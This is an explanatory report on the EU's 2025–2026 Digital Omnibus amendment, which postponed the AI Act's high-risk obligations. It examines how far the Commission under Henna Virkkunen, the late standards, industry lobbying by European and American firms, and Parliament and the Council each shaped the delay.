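# Who drove the EU's Digital Omnibus to delay AI Act obligations

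## What the Digital Omnibus changed in the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI (in Brussels, an "omnibus" is one law that changes several others). The amendment became law in July 2026. It postponed the duties for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk by 12 or 16 months, depending on the kind of system, and took effect six days before the earliest of them were due to apply. This sort of postponement is known in Brussels as "stop the clock".

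The possible drivers of the delay are Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President in charge of digital policy, and her officials; companies and their trade associations; the US government; national governments; and Members of the European Parliament (MEPs). Judging how much each contributed starts with knowing which obligations were delayed, by how long, and who had the legal power to delay them.

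### High-risk systems and the original timetable

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's web page *AI Act* illustrates with examples. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. Systems at the lowest level pose little or no risk and carry almost no duties. High-risk systems, the level just below the banned practices, can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, so companies may sell and use them only under strict conditions. These conditions cover data quality, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness.

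The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two ways, each named after an annex to the Act. Annex III covers systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting CVs for a recruiter, scoring credit to decide who gets a loan, marking exams automatically, or remote biometric identification. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. The Commission gives the example of AI in a surgical robot.

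The original timetable phased in the Act over three years. The bans applied from 2 February 2025. The duties for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include those behind chatbots, followed on 2 August 2025. The general date of application, which covered the duties for Annex III systems, was 2 August 2026. The duties for Annex I systems were to apply a year later, from 2 August 2027.

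The Act sets out the high-risk duties in general terms, so companies could not easily prepare for them from its text alone. Harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standards bodies, turn the duties into concrete steps, and a firm that follows them is legally presumed to comply. By November 2025 the standards were late, and so was the naming of many competent authorities, the national bodies that each member state must name to enforce the Act. The Commission gave these delays as its reason for acting.

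### From a trigger to fixed dates

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal of 19 November, did not simply swap one date for another. It tied the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of the missing tools. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, gives the periods and the limits. The mechanism had three steps:

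1. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that enough support for compliance was available. Harmonised standards would count, and so would Commission guidelines or "common specifications", the technical rules that the Commission can write itself where standards are missing.
2. That decision would start a transition period of 6 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems, after which the duties would apply.
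3. If the decision came late or never came, the duties would apply anyway, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Two days after publishing the proposal, the Commission presented it to national officials in the Council. Its slides, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), label the decision a "trigger" and the two outer dates "Rules apply in any case".

The design gave the Commission considerable control over the length of the delay. If the Commission had confirmed the tools on 27 July 2026, the day the amendment entered into force, the Annex III duties would have applied as early as late January 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have changed nothing for Annex III systems, because six months later the outer date would already have passed. This flexibility created uncertainty for companies, since a maker of Annex III systems might have learned its real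 deadline only six months ahead.

The adopted law sets fixed dates and contains no trigger. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrites Article 113 of the AI Act so that the Annex III duties start on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties eight months later, on 2 August 2028. No Commission decision can bring those dates forward. The link to standards remains only in recital 40, part of the explanatory preamble, under which the Commission "should ensure" that support measures are in place in due time. The recital sets no condition, so the Annex III duties apply from 2 December 2027 even if the standards are still missing.

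That could well happen for some of them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then, and the rest were still in development.

Both fixed dates are exactly the latest dates in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. Parliament and the Council therefore kept the Commission's maximum delay and made it certain, which removed the chance of a shorter one. The Commission's text is the starting point for explaining who chose the length of the delay, but explaining who removed the trigger requires looking at the negotiations of 2026.

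Under the original Act, the duties of a company that sells a CV-screening tool would have begun on 2 August 2026. Under the proposal, the date would have depended on when the Commission confirmed that compliance tools were available. If it had done so on 1 March 2027, the duties would have begun on 1 September 2027. Under the adopted law, they begin on 2 December 2027. The table also includes the maker of a surgical robot.

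| Version of the law | CV-screening tool (Annex III) | AI in a surgical robot (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Proposal, if the Commission confirms the tools on 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Proposal, if the Commission never confirms them | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Adopted law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is thus 16 months for Annex III systems (17 if both August 2026 and December 2027 are counted) and 12 months for Annex I systems.

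For some products the effect lasts longer. Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The cut-off for this exemption moved along with the start date. If the company first sells its CV-screening tool in October 2027, the tool stays outside the high-risk duties for as long as its design remains essentially the same. On the original timetable, it would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Recital 39 extends the exemption to every further copy of the same type and model. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

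### The other changes, and what stayed

Parliament and the Council departed from the Commission's proposal on several other points. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI systems know enough about them (AI literacy). The Commission wanted to move that duty to itself and the member states. The adopted law leaves it with companies but weakens it, so they must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission also proposed to drop the registration of systems that operate in an Annex III field but that their providers judge not to be high-risk. The law keeps the registration but shortens the form.

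The Commission got much of what it sought on supervision. Its AI Office, which already oversees general-purpose AI models, now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The law also bans "nudification" apps, which produce realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission had proposed nothing like this ban, which applies from 2 December 2026.

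Makers of Annex I systems gained other concessions besides more time. The law narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer makes a product high-risk. Machinery no longer falls directly under the Act. Instead, the Commission is to add equivalent requirements to the separate EU regulation on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission is to limit individual duties where product law already gives the same protection.

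The list of uses in Annex III stayed the same, and the duties attached to those uses changed little. On this basis, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems, criticizes the changes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* as "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gave itself more time. That description is fair for CV-screening tools but much less so for machinery.

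The amendment also left the duties for general-purpose AI models unchanged. These had applied since August 2025, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported on 2 August 2026 that the Commission's power to enforce them had begun on schedule. This matters for any claim that the largest American AI companies obtained the delay for themselves, because OpenAI and Google gained no extra time for the duties on their models. They did gain some time to mark the output of their generative AI systems as artificial. Providers of such systems already on the market received four more months, until 2 December 2026, although the Commission had proposed six.

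### Who decides, and when they decided

The amendment went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. Only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, can each amend the proposal, and both must approve the same text for it to become law. They usually agree on that text in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that the Commission also attends. The European Council, a separate body in which heads of state and government meet regularly, can call on the Commission to act but has no vote on legislation.

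Nobody else has a formal role, so companies, trade associations and foreign governments can influence the outcome only by persuading someone inside these institutions. This is why evidence of meetings and private contacts matters so much in the argument over the delay. EU governments and MEPs could press the Commission for a postponement before November 2025, when they were outside the drafting process, and had a vote on it afterwards.

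The procedure took a little over eight months. According to Niestadt's updated summary, the proposal came on 19 November 2025, the Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, and the negotiators reached agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the result on 16 June, by a wide margin according to its press release of that day, *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June. (The timeline from Parliament's research service puts the adoption at 29 May, which conflicts with the dates in the law's footnotes.) The regulation is dated 8 July. It was published on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

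New EU laws normally take effect twenty days after publication. This one took effect after three because, according to recital 46, the general application of the AI Act was imminent. Without a new law in force by 2 August 2026, the duties for Annex III systems would have started then as originally planned. Parliament or the Council could therefore have stopped the delay by rejecting the text, or simply by failing to agree before August, but neither did. No government or MEP, however, could have proposed the amendment without the Commission.

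## What Virkkunen and the Commission said and did

### Virkkunen's office and mandate

Henna Virkkunen, a centre-right Finnish politician and former MEP, has been the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy since December 2024. The department that drafts the EU's digital laws, which includes the AI Office, reports to her. She can decide alone what her officials work on, whom she meets and what she says in public, but only the full college of commissioners, one from each member state, can propose a law. The college adopts every proposal jointly, by majority if it comes to a vote, after other departments have commented on the draft. The Digital Omnibus on AI was therefore legally an act of the whole Commission under its President, Ursula von der Leyen.

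Simplification was part of Virkkunen's job from the start. Von der Leyen's political guidelines for 2024–2029 made lighter regulation a goal of the whole Commission, and every commissioner has to hold two "implementation dialogues" a year with interested parties. CADE's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays* (2025) traces Virkkunen's own promises to cut red tape to her confirmation hearing in Parliament in November 2024, where she pledged to list every reporting duty that EU digital law imposes on companies. In February 2025 the Commission set out its simplification plans, which aimed to cut recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion before its term ends. Niestadt notes that the Commission's 2025 work programme scheduled a digital package for the last quarter of the year.

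The Commission had planned a digital omnibus about four months before ministers formally raised a postponement of the AI Act. It had not yet promised to postpone any part of the Act, which it tentatively planned to evaluate in 2029. From April to 4 June 2025, it consulted companies on what made the Act hard to apply.

### Her public position, June to October 2025

Two days after the consultation closed, Virkkunen met the national digital ministers in Luxembourg, some of whom wanted more time. heise's *AI Regulation* reports that she avoided a clear commitment. If standards and specifications were not ready in time, she said, the EU "should not rule out postponing parts of the AI Act" in the coming months. She also warned that even discussing a delay would make companies less willing to apply the rules. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*,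 adds that she cautioned against compromising legal certainty. The Commission itself would judge whether her condition for a delay, late standards, was met.

In early July the Commission gave conflicting signals. Virkkunen said a decision on postponement would come by late August, according to *A view from Brussels*, Roccia's opinion piece for the IAPP (an association of privacy professionals). On 4 July Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. The IAPP's news report on his briefing also cites a second spokesperson, who had said "all options remain open" for the omnibus.

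The statements conflict less than they seem to. Regnier spoke four weeks before the duties for general-purpose AI models were due to start, and he cited the Commission's obligation to uphold legal deadlines. The Commission can propose changes to a law in force but cannot suspend it. Virkkunen had kept the option of a delay open. But Regnier made no exception for the high-risk duties due in 2026, so a company that relied on his words would have been misled.

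Her late-August date fits the condition she had set in June. Member states had until 2 August to name their competent authorities, and the European standards bodies had until 31 August to deliver the harmonised standards. The standards bodies and many of the states missed their deadlines, but the Commission still gave no public answer. When it opened its call for evidence in September, Virkkunen described the package only in general terms. The payments news site PYMNTS quotes her as saying it would mean "less paperwork, fewer overlaps and less complex rules", with no loss of online fairness and safety.

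### The drafts of November 2025

The *Financial Times* published the first detailed account of the text on 7 November, in a report that The Irish Times also ran as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act*. It described a one-year "grace period" for companies that broke the rules on the highest-risk uses of AI. Three days later, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) contradicted this, reporting that the draft contained no "stop-the-clock" for the AI Act.

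*LEAKED* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, largely explains the contradiction. It describes the one-year period as applying to the duty to mark the output of generative AI, and only for systems already on the market. It lists no delay for high-risk systems. The *Financial Times* report also supports this reading. The passage it quotes from the draft, about giving providers time to adapt, concerns generative AI, and its date for the first fines, August 2027, matches the one CMS gives. Probably all three accounts describe the same draft and the newspaper attached the grace period to the wrong duty. A separate draft with a one-year delay for high-risk systems may have existed, but these reports do not establish that.

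| Text | High-risk duties | Marking of generative AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, as the *Financial Times* described it on 7 November | One-year "grace period" for companies in breach | One year for systems already on the market; fines from August 2027 |
| Leaked draft, as CMS summarised it on 10 November | No delay listed | One year for systems already on the market; fines from 2 August 2027 |
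| Proposal of 19 November | Up to 16 months (Annex III) or 12 months (Annex I) | Six months for systems already on the market |

On this reading, the postponement of the high-risk duties entered the text less than two weeks before the Commission adopted it. The late changes also halved the extra time for generative AI. They therefore helped makers of hiring and credit-scoring tools but left providers of chatbots and image generators with less time to comply than previously planned.

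No public record explains the change. Officials told the *Financial Times* that the Commission was still discussing the draft informally, both internally and with national capitals, and one spoke of "engaging" with Washington. A spokesperson said that "various options are being considered" and confirmed talks about delaying "targeted parts" of the Act, even if the leaked draft left out the delay.

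Commission officials had also been gathering figures that could support a delay well before the leak. Between 16 and 30 September they surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that have pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and asked how much compliance costs would rise without harmonised standards. The answers later became the basis for the estimated savings from the new timeline. The survey makes it less likely that the delay was a sudden idea in November, but it doesn't prove that officials had already chosen to postpone, because the standards were late and anyone studying the Act's costs would have asked the same thing.

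The final design surprised Caroli, who had worked on the original AI Act as a parliamentary adviser. She wrote in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that she had not known a Commission decision could make a regulation apply earlier. She also noted that the liberal, Socialist and Green groups in Parliament had reacted strongly to the leaked versions. The Commission still added a longer delay after those reactions.

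When the proposal came out, the Commission blamed slow implementation by member states and said companies needed time to adapt, according to Armangau's Euronews article *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) quotes the defence that "simplification is not deregulation".

In November 2026 Virkkunen sent Parliament and the Council her annual progress report. The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification* summarises the report. It lists the two omnibus proposals among the main efforts "under her leadership", credits them with giving "a clear path for developing responsible AI in Europe", and announces further "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law. The Commission was now presenting the omnibus that contained the postponement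 as one of her achievements, whereas in June 2025 she had presented postponement as a fallback in case the standards were late.

### Did late standards and authorities require the delay?

In slides for national officials, the Commission gave two reasons for the new timeline: late standards had created legal uncertainty, and delays in setting up national authorities had hindered preparation. The fullest account is in the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis that accompanied the proposal.

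Both delays were real. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the standards. It did not update the request to match the final text until June 2025, less than three months before the deadline. As for the authorities, the staff document says that "many" member states missed their date but gives no number. Armangau quotes the head of TIC Council, the trade association for testing and certification companies, as saying that until a state has the required structures, the bodies that check products cannot get official approval to work under the Act.

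Companies can still comply when standards are late, because using them is voluntary, as the Commission acknowledged in the staff document. But without standards, a company loses clear guidance, the legal presumption that it complies, and sometimes the right to assess its own system instead of paying an outside body. Late standards therefore make compliance more expensive and riskier, especially for small companies. The Commission could have tried to fill the gap itself with common specifications.

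The argument about authorities is weaker for Annex III systems than for products. Makers of most Annex III systems, such as CV-screening tools, assess these themselves without an outside body; the main exception is biometrics. Outside bodies matter most for Annex I systems such as surgical robots, but the duties for those were not due until August 2027, two years after the missed deadline. Yet Annex III systems received the longer postponement. Without authorities, some countries would still have had no supervisor for the Annex III duties, but that affects enforcement more than companies' preparations.

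The Commission itself was responsible for a third shortage, that of guidance. Its proposal listed twelve sets of guidelines still in preparation, including those on which systems count as high-risk and how to meet the high-risk requirements. The AI Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish the guidelines on classification, and Digital Watch's *EU AI Act changes aim to ease high-risk compliance pressure* reports that it missed its high-risk deadline. In the AI Pact survey, 75% of those who answered a question about difficulties named unclear requirements and a lack of guidance, while 52.5% named late standards. The proposal's explanatory memorandum mentioned missing guidance, but the slide on the timeline named only the two delays for which others were mainly responsible.

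In its proposed mechanism, the Commission treated six months as enough time between the arrival of compliance tools and the start of the Annex III duties. Keeping the start date of 2 August 2026 would therefore have required the tools to be ready by 2 February 2026, eleven weeks after the proposal. That was unrealistic, so some delay followed from the Commission's premise that companies need the tools first. The latest start date, in December 2027, allowed for tools arriving as late as June 2027, 21 months after the standards bodies missed their deadline. The staff document does not explain why the Commission chose that margin.

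Later events support a long delay. Only one standard for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, so a six-month delay would have ended before companies had most of the standards. But this justifies a long delay only if the duties must wait for the standards, and the adopted law drops that condition. The missing standards and authorities explain why the Commission acted and why a very short delay would have achieved little. They did not require a delay of 16 months for one group and 12 for the other, or rule out alternatives such as keeping the date and suspending fines for a year.

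### Whom the Commission consulted

Some companies had asked for that alternative. The Commission's call for evidence on the whole digital package ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025 and received 512 replies. Business associations sent 35.9% of them and companies 27.2%, together nearly two thirds. NGOs, trade unions and consumer organisations together sent about 13%. The timing of the high-risk rules was the most debated point on AI.

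A broad majority of the business respondents, especially the large ones, wanted to change the timeline, but they disagreed about how:

- Some wanted a grace period, usually of one year, without penalties.
- Others wanted to postpone the duties until the standards were published, with suggestions ranging from 6 to 24 months.
- A further group preferred sector-specific rules or a phased start, an idea popular with makers of medical devices and machinery.

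The Commission's proposal resembles a mixture of the second and third ideas, with a link to standards and a later date for products. The Commission's choice was therefore among the options business had put forward, but the resemblance doesn't establish whether the replies influenced that choice or officials had already settled on it.

Almost all the NGOs opposed changing the timeline, arguing that it would discourage companies that were about to invest in compliance. Virkkunen had voiced a similar worry in June. Some standardisation bodies agreed with the NGOs, although delay in standardisation was the main official reason for postponing the obligations. Small companies often asked for templates, subsidised assessments and guidance "rather than legal changes necessarily".

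The other consultations were narrower. On 16 September, the day the call for evidence opened, the Commission held a two-and-a-half-hour online "reality check" on the AI Act, a meeting at which officials discuss with selected companies how a law works in practice. Officials chose ten companies from the applicants, and a business association and two civil society organisations also took part. The business association put the cost of compliance at €100,000 for each high-risk project. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment had estimated at most around €10,000 per company, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The figures don't measure quite the same thing, and the higher one came from an interested party, but the gap justified a closer study.

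Virkkunen held implementation dialogues on data policy on 1 July and cybersecurity on 15 September, but neither covered the AI Act. Her colleague Michael McGrath held one on data protection. The formal record therefore contains no public discussion of the AI Act's timeline chaired by the commissioner responsible. The Commission also mentions "a large number" of bilateral meetings in 2025, but the staff document does not list who attended.

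### The missing impact assessment and the estimated savings

The Commission normally prepares an impact assessment, a formal comparison of policy options and their effects, before proposing a major law. For the omnibus, it published only the staff document. It justified this in the explanatory memorandum by calling the amendments "technical in nature" and arguing that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

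Niestadt contrasts this with the Commission's guidance, which requires an impact assessment when a proposal would have major effects and the Commission has a choice between alternatives. Under an agreement between the EU institutions, initiatives in the annual work programme should also have one as a general rule. In a resolution of 11 September 2025, two months before the omnibus, Parliament asked for impact assessments of all legislative proposals. Armangau quotes Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird, who predicted that MEPs would resist the omnibus because it bypassed the usual steps.

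The Commission had a case for speed, because a full assessment takes time and the amendment had to become law before August 2026 to be of any use. But the annex to the staff document contradicts the claim that there were no options to compare. It records the three approaches that businesses had suggested, and Parliament and the Council later adopted a fourth, with fixed dates.

The staff document does contain an estimate of savings. All the changes to the AI Act together would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. The largest part, €222.75 million, came from removing companies' duty to ensure AI literacy. The new timeline accounted for €68 million to €204 million, which the Commission calculated as follows:

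0.34 × (€100–500 million + €100 million) = €68–204 million

The sums in brackets are the yearly compliance and verification costs for high-risk systems, from the 2021 impact assessment. The 0.34 is the extra cost companies would face without harmonised standards, and it comes from the AI Pact survey. Of those who answered the question, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% by 50–80%, and 26.67% by 20–50%. The other 40% could not give a figure.

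The Commission does not show how it reached 34%, but taking 80% for the top group and the midpoint for the other two gives the same number (0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 = 34). The Commission therefore seems to have counted the 40% who gave no answer as zero. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57% and the top of the range to about €340 million, so in this respect the estimate is cautious. It is also fragile, because few companies answered the question. The survey drew 44 responses in all, but the percentages for this question fit only 15 or 30 replies, so the figure comes from 9 or 18 companies.

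The calculation also depends on the standards arriving. The Commission counted the extra cost of complying without them as a yearly saving because its proposal tied the duties to the availability of standards or other tools. If the standards are still missing at the fixed date of December 2027, companies will face that extra cost after all.

The Commission made no similar estimate of what people, such as job applicants rejected by a biased screening tool, would lose in the meantime. It conceded in the staff document that the new timeline "could delay" the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but judged the delay proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely costly. The Commission left this concession out of the explanatory memorandum, published the same day, and wrote there that it expected no change in the Act's impact on fundamental rights.

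## What lobbying records and press reports show

Trade associations began publishing detailed requests for a delay in June 2025, five months before the Commission proposed one. It is hard to establish whether these requests changed anyone's mind.

### Who asked for a delay, and on what terms

DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels association of technology companies and national industry groups, set out its position on 4 June 2025, the day the Commission's first consultation closed. Its *Digital simplification package* (2025) proposed that each high-risk requirement apply automatically 12 months after publication of the harmonised standard for it. The association cited internal estimates from the committee writing the standards, which suggested that the first standards might not be ready before mid-2026 and the full set not before December 2026. It also wanted to abolish the Commission's power to write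 common specifications.

Others asked for more. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, wanted at least 24 months for the high-risk duties. When the EU's heads of state and government met on 26 June, CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, urged them to instruct the Commission to pause the AI Act's deadlines until all the missing elements were in place. These included guidance for the general-purpose AI rules, which were due to apply five weeks later. In its October reply to the Commission's call for evidence, CCIA Europe (2025) said its "first priority" was a delay until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes of practice or standards became available.

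The best-known appeal came from European companies. On 3 July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative published an open letter to von der Leyen, Virkkunen and two other commissioners, asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counted 46 executives among the signatories, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. The initiative's website now lists 58. The debate over postponement had already begun. The signatories welcomed "recent discussions" about it, and Virkkunen had raised the possibility four weeks earlier.

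The Commission rejected a pause the next day, but the IAPP reports that a Commission spokesperson did not rule out allowing more time to implement the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

Meta went furthest. In its 14 October reply to the call for evidence, Meta (2025) asked the Commission to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act "so that it may be reformed". Its proposed reforms included removing the rules for general-purpose models. DIGITALEUROPE's proposal, by contrast, would have given companies time to comply with the high-risk duties.

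### European companies and American ones

The open letter is the clearest evidence that European companies, not only American ones, wanted a delay. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* notes that mainly US companies had lobbied against the Act until then. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the letter, but the American venture capital firm General Catalyst leads the initiative behind it.

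The signatories also had different stakes in the AI Act. Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs build general-purpose models, so the rules due in August 2025 affected them directly. Philips makes medical devices, which the high-risk duties cover. According to DIGITALEUROPE, cars and aircraft fall under a separate part of Annex I, where AI requirements take effect only once the Commission writes them into the law for that sector. Mercedes-Benz and Airbus therefore had less at stake in their main products than their prominence in press reports suggests, although the Act could still affect them if they use AI to screen job applicants, as any large employer may.

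The trade associations are harder to sort by nationality. Agence Europe describes CCIA Europe's members as large, mainly American digital companies, among them Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. DIGITALEUROPE's members include the largest US technology companies, European manufacturers and 43 national associations. The European AI Forum, whose president also signed the July letter, represents AI companies in Europe and called the postponement a "long-standing demand by numerous European start-ups".

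American companies could also point to European support. Meta's submission cited the European chief executives' letter and named five EU governments that wanted simpler AI rules. This makes it difficult to separate the effects of European and American lobbying. Both groups wanted more time for at least the high-risk duties.

### The January 2026 study

The most detailed case for corporate influence comes from two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares changes in the Commission's two digital omnibus proposals with passages from company and association papers. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts eight changes, seven of which match the positions of large technology companies and their associations.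 It attributes the eighth, on automated decisions, mainly to insurers.

Three of the changes concern the AI Act:

- The Commission proposed to drop registration for systems judged not to be high-risk. Dot Europe, an association of internet companies, had asked for exactly that, and DIGITALEUROPE for an end to all registration.
- It proposed to let providers of all AI systems, and not only high-risk ones, use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council had both requested this.
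- It proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. Here the study quotes CCIA Europe, DIGITALEUROPE and Meta.

On the third point, the two groups conclude that a "year-long lobby campaign by the Trump administration and Big Tech" had "clearly paid off". The quotations show that the companies wanted a delay, but the study's passage on the delay leaves out evidence that complicates this conclusion. It does not mention the open letter from European companies or discuss the late standards as a separate reason for the Commission to act.

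The Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, invited eight of those named to reply. It recorded no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft (Business and Human Rights Centre, *EU*) or from the Information Technology Industry Council (Business and Human Rights Centre, *Information Technology Industry Council did not respond*). Insurance Europe (2026) replied on 20 February and DIGITALEUROPE on 23 February. The Centre also reports that CCIA declined to comment on a second study, about a planned consumer law, and that Dot Europe did not respond to it.

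In its reply, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) objected to the label "Big Tech". It said that large technology companies are a small part of its 120 corporate members, and that all corporate members pay the same fee and have one vote each. It also said that its work on the omnibus mostly concerned industries such as machinery and health technology. These are fair objections to treating its papers as Meta's or Google's, but they do not contradict the study's narrower point that DIGITALEUROPE asked for a delay and the Commission proposed one.

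### Spending and meetings

The study also says that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose 33.6%, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Both figures come from earlier reports by the same two groups. The first is from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023), which covered 651 companies and business associations. The second is from a study of 29 October 2025, summarised in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Spending in 2021 was €97 million.

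The groups added up the amounts lobbyists declare in the EU Transparency Register, a public database. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) calls that register "riddled with inaccurate data". Among 175 entries from all sectors that declared €1 million or more, it found at least 12 that looked implausibly high. The totals are therefore approximate, but such errors would have to grow a great deal between two counts to produce a rise of a third.

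The totals cover lobbying on every EU subject, from data protection to competition law, and they include European companies. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, lists Meta as the largest spender at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each, but the Spanish operator Telefónica is also in the top ten. Nobody has published a figure for what companies spent on delaying the AI Act. (A lower figure of €73 million for 2026, which Pisonero Hernández (2026), in *Tech giants top lobbying spending*, reports, comes from a narrower count of the largest spenders and does not mean that spending fell.)

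In coverage of the October study, Kroet quotes the groups as saying that large technology companies had more than one lobby meeting a day with Commission officials, while MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) gives three a day. The difference is explained by the totals in Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, which lists 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025. Over roughly 125 working days, that is just over one meeting a day with the Commission, or three a day when meetings with MEPs are included.

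AI was the most common subject of lobbying in those months, according to MLex. This shows that the companies had frequent access to the people who would write the proposal. But the count stops in June, before the autumn consultation and the November drafts. A meeting about "AI" could also have been about the code of practice, copyright or public funding as easily as the high-risk timetable.

### Demands and results compared

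The study compares lobby papers with the Commission's proposal because no final law existed in January 2026. It starts from changes the Commission made and looks for matching requests, so it leaves out requests that failed. The table includes some of these failed requests and adds the adopted law.

| Demand | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| At least 12 months between standards and high-risk duties (DIGITALEUROPE and CCIA Europe, 2025) | 6 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I after a Commission decision, with latest dates | No link to standards |
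| Fixed dates: December 2027 and August 2028 (CCIA Europe and DIGITALEUROPE, 2026) | Latest dates only | Granted |
| Two more years for high-risk and general-purpose duties (open letter, 2025) | Up to 16 or 12 months for high-risk duties, none for general-purpose models | 16 or 12 months, none for general-purpose models |
| Pause of the whole Act (Meta, 2025) | Refused | Refused |
| Higher compute threshold for "systemic risk" (CCIA Europe, 2025) | Refused | Refused |
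| 12 more months to mark AI-generated output (CCIA Europe and DIGITALEUROPE, 2026) | 6 months, existing systems only | 4 months, existing systems only |
| No registration of systems judged not high-risk (Dot Europe, 2025) | Granted | Registration kept, with a shorter form |

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and models in this category face extra duties. Only the most powerful models are affected by this threshold. On the day of the proposal, CCIA Europe welcomed the delay but regretted that the Commission had not raised the "outdated" threshold.

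Companies thus did best on the high-risk timetable and worst on the rules for general-purpose models, which mattered most to Meta and the largest American developers. If those companies had dictated the amendment, they would more likely have done best on the general-purpose rules. The pattern fits better with a Commission that was willing to allow more time where standards were missing but not to reopen rules that already applied.

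Even the adopted timetable only loosely matches the original demand. In its *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), CCIA Europe called the six-month period for Annex III systems "too short" and the trigger mechanism "complex and arbitrary". It asked Parliament and the Council to make the latest possible dates fixed, and they did. With fixed dates, companies lost the protection that DIGITALEUROPE had first sought. Under DIGITALEUROPE's June 2025 formula, any standard published after 2 December 2026 would have delayed the matching Annex III duty beyond the date in the adopted law. Most of the standards were still in development in October 2026.

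### Why similar wording does not prove influence

A match between a lobby paper and a law is evidence of influence only if the match would have been less likely without the lobbying. Here, companies and officials could have reached the same position independently, because both knew that the standards were late and postponing the duties was an obvious response. In its paper, DIGITALEUROPE expected the full set of standards in December 2026 at the earliest. Adding the 12 months it wanted gives December 2027, the latest date the Commission later proposed for Annex III systems. The Commission may have adopted the association's reasoning, but an official who had the same forecast and thought a year was reasonable would have reached that date without reading the paper.

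The Commission can also influence what lobby groups ask for. When CCIA Europe endorsed 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 in January 2026, it was repeating the Commission's dates. None of the 2025 demands described above named either date. When hundreds of organisations respond to a consultation, nearly any change the Commission makes will match something one of them requested.

The study has stronger evidence on data protection than on the AI Act's delay, for which it has only general requests for more time. On data protection, it reproduces a specific clause that Google proposed to the German government in August 2025, which would have let companies refuse requests for personal data that required "disproportionate effort". The Commission later amended the same paragraph, but with a different test, whether the person was abusing the right.

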